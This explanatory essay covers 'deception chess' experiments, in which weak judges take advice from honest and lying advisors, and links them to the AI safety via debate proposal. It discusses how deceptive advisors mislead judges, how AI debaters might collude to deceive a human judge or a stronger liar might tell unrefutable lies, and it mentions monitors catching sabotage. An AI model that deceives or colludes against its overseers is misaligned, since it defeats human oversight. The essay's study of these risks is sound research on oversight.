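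Measuring how much damage liars do would take much more time. If judges won 85% of their games with three honest advisors and 70% when two of the three were lying, an experimenter would need about 120 games of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At the pace of the first game, those 240 games would take around 600 hours, with four people taking part in each game.

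Zane considered the result hopeful but gave several reasons it might not carry over to AI. He would have preferred a larger skill gap and more time. Aphyer rescued the judge by accident, which a hostile AI is unlikely to do. Zane expected real deception to mix a few lies with many truths, much as in this game, but with far more opportunities to deceive, any one of which could be fatal. A judge who sees through each serious lie 90% of the time has about a 35% chance of surviving ten.

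He also planned an experiment whose trials would be much shorter than a full game. In *Suggestions for chess puzzles* he asked for single positions in which one move is clearly better than all the others and ideally decides the game. Advisors rated around 2000 should almost always be able to find the move, while the judge should have no chance of finding it alone. He mostly wanted positions that depend on general judgement, because a weak player can often verify a short forced win. Using such positions would avoid the problem at moves 17 and 21, where the honest advisor didn't know the right answer either.

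Zane intended to run many more full games, with longer time limits and better-matched players, but he later wrote that he had organised only two.

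## The second deception chess game: a beginner loses with stronger advisors

For the second game, Zane found a judge who was new to chess, Max Thibodeaux. Conor Bekaert was his honest advisor, and Blake Young and Henri Lemoine were the deceptive ones. All three advisors were rated roughly 1900 on Chess.com. The opponent was Komodo 10, a bot rated 1400 on the site, 200 points below the bot in the first game. Zane again thought the rating was too high.

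Any of the advisors should have beaten this opponent comfortably. A lead of 500 points gives an expected score of about 95% under the Elo formula, and the advisors' expected score would be higher if Komodo was weaker than its rating. A newcomer playing Komodo alone would presumably lose nearly every time. The players had three hours and discussed the moves online. Zane clarified the rules but did not join the discussion of what to play.

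### From a winning position to checkmate

Max played Black and didn't know chess notation well. On move 2, the advisors suggested 2…c5 or 2…Nc6 (the three dots mark a move as Black's), but Max moved a bishop to f5, possibly because he had misunderstood them. The move did no visible harm. Komodo gave away a pawn on move 5, and Blake, one of the liars, encouraged Max to take it.

Conor had mixed success in persuading the judge. He wanted to trade bishops on move 10, but the group settled on a pawn move. On move 14, Blake and Henri wanted to attack a pawn at once, but Conor convinced Max to bring out a bishop first. The notation then caused another mistake when the advisors suggested 15…h6 and Max moved the neighbouring pawn to g6. A pawn on h6 would have guarded g5, where White's queen went two moves later.

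The queens now faced each other on the same column, and Conor strongly recommended trading them. Max was a pawn ahead, and players who are ahead usually welcome trades because they leave the opponent with fewer pieces to recover with. Blake and Henri preferred to put a knight between the queens. Max took their advice and played 17…Ng4.

It isn't clear that this was a mistake. Max won two more pawns in the next four moves, so the liars may have given him good advice, on purpose or by accident. Or Komodo may have failed to punish a bad move. But if Max had traded queens, he could not have lost his queen five moves later.

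On move 21, Max's knight captured a pawn on c2, giving check and attacking the rook in the corner. He was three pawns ahead. White's king stepped aside, and Blake suggested taking the rook. Conor insisted that this was a horrible blunder. The group felt short of time, and Max immediately took the rook with 22…Nxa1.

When Max moved his knight to c2, it stopped protecting his queen, which stood right next to White's. White took the queen. Max could have won the rook safely by capturing White's queen first. If White had recaptured, Max could have taken the rook on the next move. If White had taken the knight instead, Max would still have had his queen and White would not.

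Players usually count a queen as nine pawns and a rook as five. Max had been so far ahead that losing a queen for a rook left him only about one pawn behind by this count. But his knight never moved again, and Komodo chased his king and checkmated it with a pawn on move 34.

### Short of time and short of arguments

Zane mainly blamed the lack of time. Max often decided quickly because he was afraid of running out later, and Blake took advantage of that. But the game used only a little over two of the three hours, so Max apparently had time to spend five minutes on move 22. The pace was also close to the first game's, at just under four minutes per move. A beginner can do less with four minutes, though, if he has to work out what the advisors' words mean before comparing their suggestions.

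One commenter thought the games were too long, and that four to six games of 20 to 30 minutes would give better data than one of two hours. The judge could save time by consulting the advisors only on critical moves. Zane replied that nobody could hear and weigh the advice in under a minute, and a 20-minute limit would have left Max about 35 seconds per move. The judge would also have to recognise the critical moves, and Max played the most important move of his game immediately. Another commenter mentioned Vote Chess, in which a team discusses its moves on a private message board and might have a day for each one. This would remove the time pressure, but each game would last for weeks.

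Zane's other explanation was the skill gap. The advisors could hardly discuss any sequence longer than a move or two, so they argued about general strategic ideas. Conor found it harder to justify his suggestions this way, and Zane worried that the liars seemed to have a much greater advantage than in the first game.

This makes sense, because a sequence of moves contains claims that the judge can check. If an advisor says that White will take a certain piece, the judge can check on the board whether that capture is possible. An honest advisor can also point to the exact step where a liar's sequence fails. General principles are much harder to check. On move 17, for example, one advisor could say that you should trade pieces when you are ahead, and another that you should keep your queen when the enemy king is exposed. Both principles are good, but the judge lacks the skill to know which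 matters more in this position.

One commenter concluded from this that debate is not a good safety technique. In the commenter's view, once the skill gap is too wide, the human can follow only general rules, and both sides can appeal to those, but the right choice depends on details of the situation that the human can't distinguish.

This describes move 17 better than move 22. The argument against 22…Nxa1 needed only one move, a queen taking a queen, which even a beginner can see once somebody points it out. It didn't help Max because he moved too quickly, so the losing move is weak evidence that concrete argument fails when the skill gap is wide.

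The gap might have mattered more against a different opponent. Another commenter noted that most chess bots don't set traps, so the liars have to talk the judge into a mistake. Against an opponent who does set traps, the liars could cause a mistake just by keeping quiet. The commenter suggested a human opponent, or an easier version of LeelaQueenOdds, a program designed to beat people after starting without its queen. The honest advisor would then have to explain threats several moves deep, which Zane said the advisors couldn't do with Max.

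### Spotting the liars and losing anyway

After losing the game, Max said he had been sure that Blake was lying. He hadn't realised there were two liars, and when Zane told him, he named Henri as the second with 90% confidence. He was right about both. Alex, who had won the first game, had then given a 70% probability to a liar being the honest advisor.

It matters a lot when Max became sure that Henri was the liar. If he knew by move 22, he followed Henri's advice despite knowing this and over Conor's protest. That would be strange, though capturing a rook for nothing looks good, and a liar's advice can be sound. If losing his queen convinced him, he found the liar too late for it to help. The loss would also have made Henri easy to identify, because Conor's warning had just come true. Someone guessing between the two would have been right half the time anyway.

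Max's mistake about the number of liars may have hurt him earlier. With one liar among three advisors, any two who agree include at least one honest advisor, so following the majority is sensible. On move 17, Blake and Henri agreed and Conor disagreed. A judge who expected one liar would suspect Conor, but with two liars, the two who agree could both be lying.

Max may also have found it easier than Alex did to judge his honest advisor. The commenter Chris Land remarked that almost any human advice looks deceptive against a reasonably strong opponent, even when nobody means to deceive. A strong opponent punishes honest mistakes, and the judge can't tell them from sabotage. Zane had this problem in the first game when he recommended a move that would have trapped Alex's queen. Conor was much stronger than Komodo, so his honest advice was less likely to backfire.

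Neither game shows whether the judge became a better player.

### Is confusion part of the problem?

Zane called the notation trouble and the short time limit confounders, meaning that they might explain the loss but have little to do with deception. One commenter objected that they were part of what the experiment should measure, because people who ask AI systems for help with alignment will also be confused and won't have time to figure everything out.

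Bezzi, in *All of Bezzi's Comments + Replies*, accepted this point about time but not about notation. In chess almost all legal moves are terrible, so a beginner who keeps getting the notation wrong would lose even with three trustworthy advisors. The other commenter replied that alignment researchers constantly make errors in programming syntax and basic algebra, which could ruin the work even if every advisor were honest. Preventing such errors is the advisors' job, and an experiment should test how well they do it.

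Bezzi still wanted the judge to have some minimum skill. Bezzi compared the experiment without that minimum to giving a hard programming task and an AI advisor to a grandmother who had never written code, and said nobody would put her in charge of aligning an advanced AI. The commenter replied that perhaps nobody today understands the skills needed to align a superintelligence any better than she understands programming, and that her task might even be a better test than chess.

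Zane agreed with Bezzi about the notation. He expected people to be unsure how to align a superintelligence but not very confused about what they were trying to achieve. He conceded that the time limit was part of the design but thought a longer game would be a more accurate model.

An easy way to test Bezzi's claim is to give beginners three honest advisors and see whether they still lose. Max's game is some evidence against the claim, because he was still winning on move 22 despite having played at least one move by mistake, and probably two.

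Time pressure is harder to separate from deception. Max moved in a hurry, but a dishonest advisor had suggested the move. Three honest advisors of this strength would probably not have suggested it, and then his haste might have done no harm. If so, the time limit caused the loss only because a dishonest advisor was there to exploit it, which supports the commenter who wanted to keep the limit in the experiment.

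The argument about the advisors' job is less convincing for the other mistakes. The commenter expected honest advisors to stop and teach the notation after the first misunderstanding, and thought it would be informative if fear of the liars prevented this. But Conor and Zane both explained some notation during the opening, and Max still moved the wrong pawn on move 15. It would have been safer for Max to tell the group in plain words which piece he was about to move and where, so that any advisor could correct him.

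But Max could hardly rely on his advisors to tell him how many of them were lying, since two of the three benefited from his mistake. Zane's distinction between goals and methods doesn't cover this mistake either, because Max knew he was trying to win but was wrong about how many of his advisors wanted him to win. People who consult several AI systems could make the same mistake.

### Two games and too many differences

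It is tempting to conclude that Max lost because the skill gap was wider. Too much else changed between the games.

| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | roughly 800–900 (USCF) | new to chess |
| Advisors | roughly 1500–1600 (USCF) | roughly 1900 (Chess.com) |
| Opponent's rating on Chess.com | 1600 | 1400 |
| Liars the judge expected | two | one |
| Result | win | loss |
| Judge's opinion afterwards | 70% on a liar being honest | right about both liars |

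The skill gap between Max and the advisors is uncertain. USCF and Chess.com ratings aren't directly comparable, so Max's advisors were not necessarily 300 points stronger than Alex's, and nobody estimated Max's rating. The gap was almost certainly wider than in Alex's game, but mostly because Max knew so little chess, which would make games harder to win even with honest advisors.

Chance is another explanation. If the gap made no difference and every judge had an even chance of winning, one win and one loss would be the most likely result of two games.

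A proper test would measure how much liars lower the judges' winning rate, compared with three honest advisors, at both a narrow gap and a wide one. Suppose the rate fell from 85% to 70% at the narrow gap and from 85% to 55% at the wide one. The experimenter would need about 250 games in each of the four conditions, or 1,000 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting that liars did more damage at the wide gap.

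Zane had far fewer people to choose from. He writes in *Deception Chess* that the players in the first game were the only people available. After the second game, he still had few potential advisors for the longer games he planned.

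## Written arguments over two chess positions

*Suggestions for chess puzzles* credits Richard Willis with giving Zane the idea of testing judges on single positions. Willis tried a version himself in November 2023. In *AI debate*, Willis (2023) wrote both sides of an argument over each of two positions and invited LessWrong readers to choose a move. He asked them not to use an engine and, if possible, not to move the pieces. He thought the positions would suit players rated below about 1700 on Chess.com.

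In the fixed debate, readers could only read the advisors' arguments. Black could capture White's queen with Qxb5 and lose its own in return, or play Qc5 and leave the trade to White. The honest advisor recommended Qc5, arguing that Black would drive White's queen away with a pawn and then put a bishop on b3, where it would control an important column and attack a pawn. The deceptive advisor recommended Qxb5, arguing that it could leave White with two pawns on the same column and give Black's knight an excellent square. Each advisor made a case, read one objection from the other and replied to it.

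In the open debate, readers could question both advisors in the comments, and Willis answered on the advisors' behalf. White had a pawn on g4 and wanted to push it to g5 to attack Black's king. The honest advisor recommended protecting the pawn first with h3. The deceptive advisor recommended h4, which prepares the push immediately but leaves the g4 pawn unprotected. Willis told readers only that at least one advisor was deceptive.

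### Who chose what

Five readers answered, two of them in both debates.

| Reader's stated strength | Debate | Choice | Main reason | Better of the two? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2100 (USCF) | fixed | Qxb5 | natural move; the case against it seemed to be nonsense | no |
| 1900 (Chess.com) | fixed | Qxb5 | damaged White's pawns and left Black solid | no |
| about 1450 (Chess.com), rusty | fixed | Qxb5 | agreed with Qc5, but its defender's analysis looked deceptive | no |
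| about 1400 (Chess.com) | fixed | leaned towards Qc5 | the other advisor had ignored one of White's replies | yes |
| not stated | fixed | Qc5 | Qxb5 looked like the move a human would think of | yes |
| about 1450 (same reader as above) | open | h4 | trusted its advisor after questioning both | no |
| about 1400 (same reader as above) | open | leaned towards h3 | the other advisor had ignored one of Black's replies | yes |

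Three of the seven choices were good, about what you'd expect from coin flips. The three strongest readers to state a rating all got the fixed debate wrong, though with so few readers this could easily be chance. Willis admitted that the 2100-rated reader was better at chess than he was, so this reader wasn't really a weaker player judging a stronger one. He asked them to stay out of the open debate in case they solved it for everyone.

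### A good argument that nobody noticed

The 2100-rated player spent a few minutes on the position and dismissed the honest advisor's objection to Qxb5 as "total nonsense". Willis replied that the objection was his genuine opinion. He agreed that Qxb5 left Black better off, but thought White could probably hold a draw. He thought his explanations had left out how dominant Black becomes once the bishop reaches b3. The player then admitted not noticing that the bishop would attack a pawn from there.

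The honest advisor had mentioned this in half a sentence, after a line of 19 half-moves (a half-move is one player's turn) that Willis had included to rebut the deceptive advisor. The 1900-rated reader couldn't follow that line in their head and doubted that it mattered, since the position didn't seem to depend on any one sequence.

The reader rated about 1450 tried harder, spending 20 to 25 minutes. They sided with the honest advisor at first, but grew less confident after finding a strong bishop move for Black that the advisor's line had left out. They also wondered why White couldn't take an undefended knight. Stockfish later confirmed that the bishop move was best and showed that taking the knight would have allowed checkmate in two. The reader had lost faith in the honest advisor partly because it overlooked the bishop move and partly because it didn't discuss taking the knight. They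 still agreed with Qc5 when they abandoned it.

They also suspected that the reading order had mattered. By the time they began to doubt the honest advisor, they were too tired to check the deceptive one as carefully, and they thought they might have distrusted whichever advisor they examined first. They would have preferred to see the whole argument about one move before starting on the other.

The two readers who preferred Qc5 had reasons that are hard to recommend. The one rated about 1400 was wary because the deceptive advisor assumed that White would recapture the queen with a pawn and never mentioned the knight. The 2100-rated player noticed this too, but saw that the other advisor also left out the knight, and chose Qxb5. Willis had omitted the knight to save space. The reader who gave no rating guessed that Willis had first thought of Qxb5 himself and then found Qc5 with a computer.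 They were about 60% confident of this and said it would rather spoil the experiment if true. Willis had actually taken the position from a book of exercises. The reader also had a chess argument against Qxb5, but it overlooked a rook move that answers White's threat.

### How much can a reader check?

*Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* has a simple model of why long lines defeat most readers. Let Δ be the gap in centipawns between the best move and the second best, and Δ₀ the smallest gap that a player can reliably detect. The probability of picking the better of the two is

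p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀))

The model sets Δ₀ at 100 for beginners, 50 for intermediate players and 10 for experts. With a gap of 50 centipawns, beginners pick the better move about 62% of the time, intermediate players 73% and experts 99%. If every half-move in a line had this gap, the chance of getting eight in a row right would be about 2% for beginners, 8% for intermediate players and 95% for experts. Willis's readers had an easier task in one respect, because the advisor had written down the moves. But to confirm that neither side had a better move at any point, they would have had to find the best moves themselves.

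Shorter explanations leave out more replies. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, measured how much this worsens players' results when the advice is honest. They gave 30 university students puzzles from a chess manual, with no advice, with the manual's solution, or with an explanation written by OpenAI's o3 model from Stockfish's analysis. At each of the opponent's turns, the researchers tried up to three strong replies and continued with the one that the student handled worst. They scored the final positions by the student's chance of winning.

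Students scored 0.437 without advice, 0.531 with the manual's solution and 0.513 with o3's explanation. Perfect play would have scored 0.722, so honest written advice closed at most a third of the gap. When the opponent always played the engine's first choice, students scored 0.452 without advice, 0.573 with the manual's solution and 0.604 with o3's explanation. The o3 explanation described the expected line well but left students less prepared for the alternatives.

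A liar can leave out the one reply to a move that matters, but honest advisors also have to leave out most replies, so an omission is poor evidence of deception.

### Questioning both advisors

In the open debate, the engine evaluated h3 at about +2 pawns and h4 at about −2. The Lichess formula converts these values to winning chances of about 68% and 32%. The engine evaluated two other moves discussed, Kh1 and g5, at 0.

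The reader with a rating of about 1450 questioned both advisors. They asked the honest advisor where to put a rook and what it thought of a position they had reached while experimenting. They asked the deceptive advisor whether White's king would be too exposed after h4, what would happen if Black's queen took the pawn, and how Black was supposed to equalise after h3. Then they bluffed, telling both advisors that they trusted neither, would play either g5 or Kh1, and wanted a quick opinion on which was better. After reading the replies, they gave a 75% probability that the deceptive advisor was trustworthy and played h4. Either g5 or Kh1 would have kept the game level.

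The reader had missed Black's simplest reply to h4, taking the pawn on g4. The deceptive advisor had mentioned this reply at the beginning and claimed that White would then win a rook for a knight by force. The sequence works and White comes out ahead in material, but Black is still winning. The reader had seen the extra material and looked no further. Even with Stockfish's analysis in front of them, they couldn't see after six more moves why Black was winning, and said they would never have found it in a real game.

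Max had mostly heard general principles. This reader got a concrete sequence of moves and could follow it, but the lie was in the evaluation of the final position.

The honest advisor came close to exposing this. In reply to the bluff, it warned that the same sequence after Kh1 would win the same material and still leave Black slightly better. The reader doesn't seem to have connected this with h4 and never asked the honest advisor about Black's capture. Willis didn't let the advisors respond to each other, so the honest one could not raise the objection itself.

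The deceptive advisor's other bluff was that Black could hold the position after h3 by bringing a knight to e4. According to Willis, White can exchange the knight and win the endgame because Black's remaining bishop is bad. The deceptive advisor had recommended this exchange when defending h4, but left it out of the sample line after h3. Willis thought asking the honest advisor about either claim would have revealed the disagreement, although the reader would still have had to decide whom to believe.

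Before learning the answer, the reader thought more time might raise their confidence to about 85%. Afterwards, they concluded that they had been far too confident and would have needed to ask the honest advisor at least two more questions to catch the mistake. All their traps involved the knight move to e4, so the deceptive advisor could answer every question well and look more trustworthy each time. A judge who can't see where the flaw might be will mostly ask about other things.

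### Flaws in the test

Willis wrote the arguments for all four advisors. In the open debate, he suspected that the reader was bluffing, and realised that both of his advisors would suspect it too. When the reader asked about g5, the honest and deceptive advisors gave the same continuation in almost the same words. If different people had written the advisors' replies, they might have disagreed in ways that helped the reader identify the deceptive one. Willis also found it hard to argue persuasively for either side, and a more persuasive writer in either role could have changed the results.

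A more basic problem with the fixed debate was that Black stood better after either move, so the 2100-rated player was right to feel comfortable with Qxb5, and a reader who chose it lost little. Willis conceded that he should have picked a position with a larger difference between the moves. The wrong choices in the fixed debate are therefore weaker evidence about deception than the choice of h4.

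The readers selected themselves, and two were stronger than the intended players. Nobody knows how many people looked at the positions and gave up. The board for the open debate was also missing a white knight until a reader pointed it out. A reader who can guess which move came from a computer by how unnatural it looks doesn't need to evaluate the arguments. An experimenter could remove that clue by choosing positions in which the natural-looking move is correct about half the time.

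### Single positions or whole games?

None of these flaws rules out single positions as a method, and they take much less time than games. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a judge who is right 70% of the time from one who guesses, at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter would need about 47 positions. At 20 minutes each, that is about 16 hours, or the time Alex would have needed for six games. The advisors could write their arguments beforehand, and many judges could read the same ones.

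In a single position the judge also can't learn whom to trust by watching how earlier advice turned out. This makes the judge's task harder, but it tests more directly whether they can evaluate an argument. A liar doesn't have to guess when the game will end, which Aphyer failed by getting wrong, or spend 20 moves building trust.

But a single position gives the judge help that a game doesn't. The judge knows that this move matters, whereas Max played his losing move in a hurry. The judge also has a short list of moves, one of which is good. Land, a FIDE Master, thinks players choose weak moves mostly because they never see the strong one. When he offers students three moves and asks which is best, they pick one and explain why, but miss a fourth that is immediate checkmate. He suggests that a deceiver could exploit this by recommending a weak move over even weaker ones without mentioning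 the strong one. Willis's deceptive advisors could not do this, because an honest advisor was always there to name the better move.

Finding suitable positions is also difficult. Someone who replied to Zane's request suggested composed problems in which one side must find the only winning sequence. These have a clear answer, but most are so hard that even advisors rated 2000 would struggle to solve them without looking up the solution.

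How hard it is to tell two moves apart depends on more than the size of the difference between them. Brendan Long's app, described in *a chess training app for imitation learning*, shows people two moves without arguments and asks which is better. It aims for pairs that the user will get right 80% of the time. The median difference in winning chances is 44 percentage points for users in the lowest band of the app's own rating scale, 31.5 for those between 1200 and 1600, and 6.5 for those between 2400 and 2800. The app also takes into account how far ahead one must look to see the difference, and it gives weaker users pairs where a shallow search is enough. The 35-point difference between h3 and h4 seems about the right size for a middling user, but seeing the problem with h4 required a much deeper search.

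### How much can one recommendation reveal?

Suppose the advisors are honest and differ only in strength. Muireall, another LessWrong user, described two models of chess that lead to very different conclusions about whether a judge could identify the better advisor from a single move.

In one model, a game is a series of about 30 equally noisy decisions. Say that the stronger player's move is better than the weaker player's by m on average, with a standard deviation of s. Over 30 independent moves the advantage adds up to 30m, but the noise grows only to √30 × s. The stronger player therefore comes out ahead with probability

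Φ(√30 × m/s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A 300-point rating gap gives an expected score of about 0.849. Ignoring draws, this means that √30 × m/s is about 1.03 and m/s is about 0.188. For a single move, the probability is

Φ(0.188) ≈ 0.57

So a gap that shows in 85% of games shows in only about 57% of single moves. Raising this to 95% would take more than 75 moves, even for an observer who could measure exactly how good each move was. Muireall calculates that if 300 points make one distinguishable level, about ten levels separate a weak player from the best engines, and dividing by √30 leaves fewer than two for a single move.

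In the other model, rare blunders decide games. On most moves both players do equally well and the judge learns nothing, but on a pivotal move the difference between them is nearly as clear as in a whole game. If one move in 30 is pivotal and reveals the stronger player 85% of the time, a move picked at random does so only about 51% of the time, compared with 57% in the noisy model. But an experimenter who picks the pivotal move gets almost all the information in the game from one position.

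Muireall's impression is that a player's worst move explains the result of a chess game better than their average move does. Two studies give this some support. Barthelemy (2023), in *Statistical analysis of chess games*, measured the gap between the best and second-best moves in about 100 games between top human players and about 100 between engines, leaving out exchanges of pieces. Games alternated between quiet stretches, where the gap was small, and volatile ones, where it could reach hundreds of centipawns. The frequency of a gap of size Δ was roughly proportional to Δ^(−1.84). If this held exactly, about one in seven of the positions with a gap above 10 centipawns would have a gap above 100, and about one in twelve a gap above 200. Large gaps are uncommon but not extremely rare, and no sharp line separates pivotal moves from the rest. In some positions with a large gap, the best move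 will be obvious to everyone.

Zhou, Fu and Yang (2026), in *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess*, built a rating system that uses the quality of individual moves as well as results, and found that it responded faster than Elo when a player's strength changed. Part of their analysis assumes that a player's centipawn losses follow an exponential distribution, so small losses are common and large ones rare. If two players lose 30 and 50 centipawns per move on average, a perfect move is then only about 1.7 times as likely to come from the stronger player as from the weaker one, while a 300-centipawn blunder is about 33 times as likely to come from the weaker player. The rating system therefore concentrates on blunders.

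If every move matters a little, a liar can recommend slightly inferior moves throughout the game and never say anything that looks like a lie. If a few moves decide the game, an experimenter can ask the judge about one of them, as Willis did with h3 and h4, but this helps only if the judge can see the difference between the options. Both models describe how much better one move is than another, which an engine can measure but Willis's readers mostly could not.

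### A baseline without deception

Muireall proposed measuring how well people choose between honest advisors before testing how much worse they do when deception is involved. The judge would first play a series of games with help from an engine of about their own strength, to establish a combined rating. They would repeat this with stronger engines, each no more than about 300 points above the last. Then they would play with help from two engines of unequal strength, without knowing which was stronger, and do the same with other randomly chosen pairs of engines.

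Depending on the version, the judge might see only each engine's top move and its score, see the predicted follow-up moves as well, or be free to use the engines however they liked. Muireall expected the last two versions to make the choice easier.

The judge's rating with both engines should fall somewhere between their ratings with each engine alone. If they can tell which advice is better, it should be close to their rating with the stronger engine. If they are guessing, it should be near the midpoint under the model where moves are equally noisy. Under the model where rare blunders decide games, it should be close to their rating with the weaker engine, because following that engine at one pivotal moment can lose the game.

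Muireall mainly wanted to know how the gap between the engines trades off against their distance from the judge. A judge might find it easier to choose between engines rated 1800 and 2100 than between engines rated 2700 and 3300, even though the second gap is twice as large. Above some level, judges might always be guessing. They might even prefer the weaker engine because it is closer to their own level and agrees with them more often.

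The experiment would have some practical problems. Strong players draw more often, which makes a given difference in skill harder to see in the results. The judge might recognise an engine by how long it takes to move or which openings it prefers. Weak engines also tend to make mistakes that no human would make, and Land says they began to imitate human errors well only in 2023.

Muireall never ran it, doubting that any result would change anyone's mind about the larger questions of AI risk.

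## Letting advisors play out their disagreement

In the least restricted version of Muireall's experiment, a judge with two engines could have them play each other from the current position and follow the winner's advice. Human advisors could do the same. One reader of *AI debate* chose h4 because they couldn't see why the position at the end of the advisor's sequence was bad. If the advisor who recommended h4 had taken White, the advisor who preferred h3 had taken Black, and they had played on to the end, the reader would only have needed to recognise checkmate.

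Someone who answered Zane's request for volunteers suggested that on every turn, the advisors play full games against each other and the judge copy the next move of whoever won most often. A liar could win only by making good moves, so the judge would get good moves whichever advisor won.

Persuasion has no effect on a playout. If Black wins after h4 with correct play, a player who finds those moves will win whatever White tries. Real advisors make mistakes, though, so a single playout can mislead. White's winning chances were about 68% after h3, the honest advisor's move, and 32% after h4, the liar's. Suppose two equally strong advisors each play White once, starting with their own move, and ignore draws. The honest advisor would win both games about 46% of the time and the liar about 10%. If they kept playing pairs until one of them won both games, the honest advisor would win about 82%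 of the time.

The main drawback is time. Two ten-minute playouts before each of Alex's 37 moves would have added more than twelve hours to a game that took two and a half. The judge could save most of this time by asking for playouts only when the advisors disagree. The same volunteer suggested a prediction market, in which the advisors bet on who would win from a given position and settle the bets by playing it out. Liars who bet on bad moves would run out of currency sooner.

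Copying the most successful advisor is risky if two of the three are lying, as in Zane's games. One liar could lose to the other on purpose to make the other look strongest. It would be safer to accept a move only after its advocate has defended it against both other advisors, because one of them is honest if the advocate is lying.

### One line instead of the whole tree

If each player has b legal moves per turn and the game continues for d half-moves, there are b^d possible lines. With 30 legal moves and ten half-moves, that is about 590 trillion. An advisor writing out a proof that White wins could omit most of them, because White needs only one good move at each turn. But the advisor would still have to cover every legal reply by Black, which takes about b^(d/2) lines, or 24 million in this example.

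Two opposed experts show the judge a single line of ten half-moves. Each expert plays the strongest move they can find, so the judge has some reason to think that the alternatives were no better. An advisor who writes an explanation has to guess which replies the judge should know about, whereas in a playout the opponent picks the most damaging reply. This only works if the opponent is strong enough to find that reply, so a line played by two beginners is poor evidence about the moves they didn't play.

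### From board games to debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using the same idea for questions outside games. It starts with an example from Go. If AlphaZero shows you a move, you can't judge it unless you are about as strong as AlphaZero. But a second copy can show you a countermove, the first can answer that, and so on until the game ends and a novice can count the score.

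In a debate, statements take the place of moves. Two AI systems answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human decides which one said the most true and useful things, and each system tries to win. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the human's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins. They never compare beaches or temperatures, because good debaters go straight to the deciding point. If Alice switches her answer to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, much as a chess player can't take back a move.

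The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, a liar would lose to an opponent who pointed out the lie. Irving and colleagues therefore hope that both systems tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium of the game, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. They think only experiments can establish whether the claim holds in a given setting.

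They support it with an argument from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources that solving them takes. Replace the human judge with a program H that can only do quick checks, meaning that its running time grows polynomially with the length of the question q. On its own, H can answer the questions in a class called P. If an advisor may hand it a solution to check, it can handle the larger class NP. With two opposed advisors taking turns, Alice can prove that the answer is yes if

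∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

In words, Alice can choose a first statement so that, whatever Bob replies, she can choose a second, and so on until H accepts. If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, perfect debaters can lead H to the right answer for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. This class includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

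Counting primes is an example of how this works outside games. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 primes below one million, which is one too many. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and at least one of those counts must be wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice splits it the same way, and after 20 rounds they are arguing about whether one number is prime. The judge adds two counts in each round and, at the end, checks whether that number is prime.

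Irving and colleagues treat this as an analogy, since real debaters aren't perfect and people aren't programs. In their one experiment, the debaters and the judge were all programs. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit, and the judge saw only six of its pixels. When the pixels were random, the judge identified the digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, accuracy rose to 88.9% if the liar had to name a false digit at the start and stick to it, but only to 74.4% if the liar could change its claim along the way. Playing out a chess move commits an advisor in much the same way, because both players have to continue from the resulting position.

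### When the liar is the better player

Irving and colleagues assume the two debaters are about equally strong. If one is much stronger, it may be able to tell lies the other can't refute. In chess you can estimate how much stronger a liar would have to be to succeed. White's 32% chance after h4 corresponds to odds of about 0.48. A rating lead of d points multiplies a player's odds by 10^(d/400), so if the two effects simply combine, a lead of about 130 points makes the playout even. A liar who was 300 points stronger would win it about 73% of the time, and in those cases the judge would conclude that a losing move was good.

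The advisors could swap sides and play again, which would show whether the move or the player was responsible for the result. But this works only if both try to win, and an advisor who dishonestly recommended h4 would want to lose when playing against it, because a loss would make the move look good.

AI debaters can avoid the problem because both can be copies of the same system. Human advisors could instead all use the same engine. One commenter on Zane's first game thought this would favour the honest advisor, because an ordinary engine is better at finding good moves than bad moves that look good. If only the liars had an engine, the commenter expected them to win easily.

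Even equally strong debaters can mislead the judge if their training goes wrong. Debaters that have both learned to be honest might forget how to point out lies, and then one could go back to lying and win for a while. They might also cooperate to deceive the judge. To discourage such collusion, Irving and colleagues make one debater's gain the other's loss. They considered rewarding both for appearing honest, but then the debaters could agree on a consistent set of lies.

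### Why Zane forbade playouts

Zane wanted his games to resemble a decision about a plan for aligning a powerful AI, and nobody can test such a plan somewhere safe before using it on Earth. He ruled out prediction markets among the advisors for the same reason. He would have let the judge consult a market of other inexperienced players, since real decision makers could do something similar, but he expected somebody to cheat with a chess engine.

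The volunteer who had suggested playouts doubted that anyone could forbid them. Suppose one advisor says that a rook move loses to a knight capture, another replies that White then wins with a queen move, and the first answers that a bishop move breaks up the attack. They have played several moves in words, and there is no clear point where this conversation becomes a playout. The volunteer suggested letting each advisor make one recommendation and perhaps answer one question from the judge, with no free discussion. Zane thought that this might work, or that a time limit too short for the advisors to get very far might.

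In the second game, the skill gap prevented playouts more effectively than any rule, because Max's advisors could hardly discuss more than a move or two. Willis's written debates came close to the suggested compromise. In the open debate, advisors weren't allowed to reply to each other, so they couldn't refute the false claim about h4. A rule strict enough to stop advisors from playing out a move may also stop them from refuting a lie about it.

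The reader who judged that debate tried playing out similar positions alone. This is a poor substitute for having the advisors play them out, because a player rated about 1450 will overlook the same things for both sides.

Zane is right that nobody can test a whole alignment plan this way, but debaters can argue about a plan without carrying it out if they reduce their disagreement to something the judge can check. Irving and colleagues point out that two people can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. Parts of an alignment plan are easy to check. If one advisor says that a monitoring program will catch a certain kind of sabotage, people can insert that kind of sabotage and see whether the program catches it. It is much harder to check how a system will behave once it is too powerful to correct.

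Few real problems have the structure that makes playouts so effective in chess. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) says that a two-player zero-sum game is already a debate about who wins, but that only a small number of problems come in that form.

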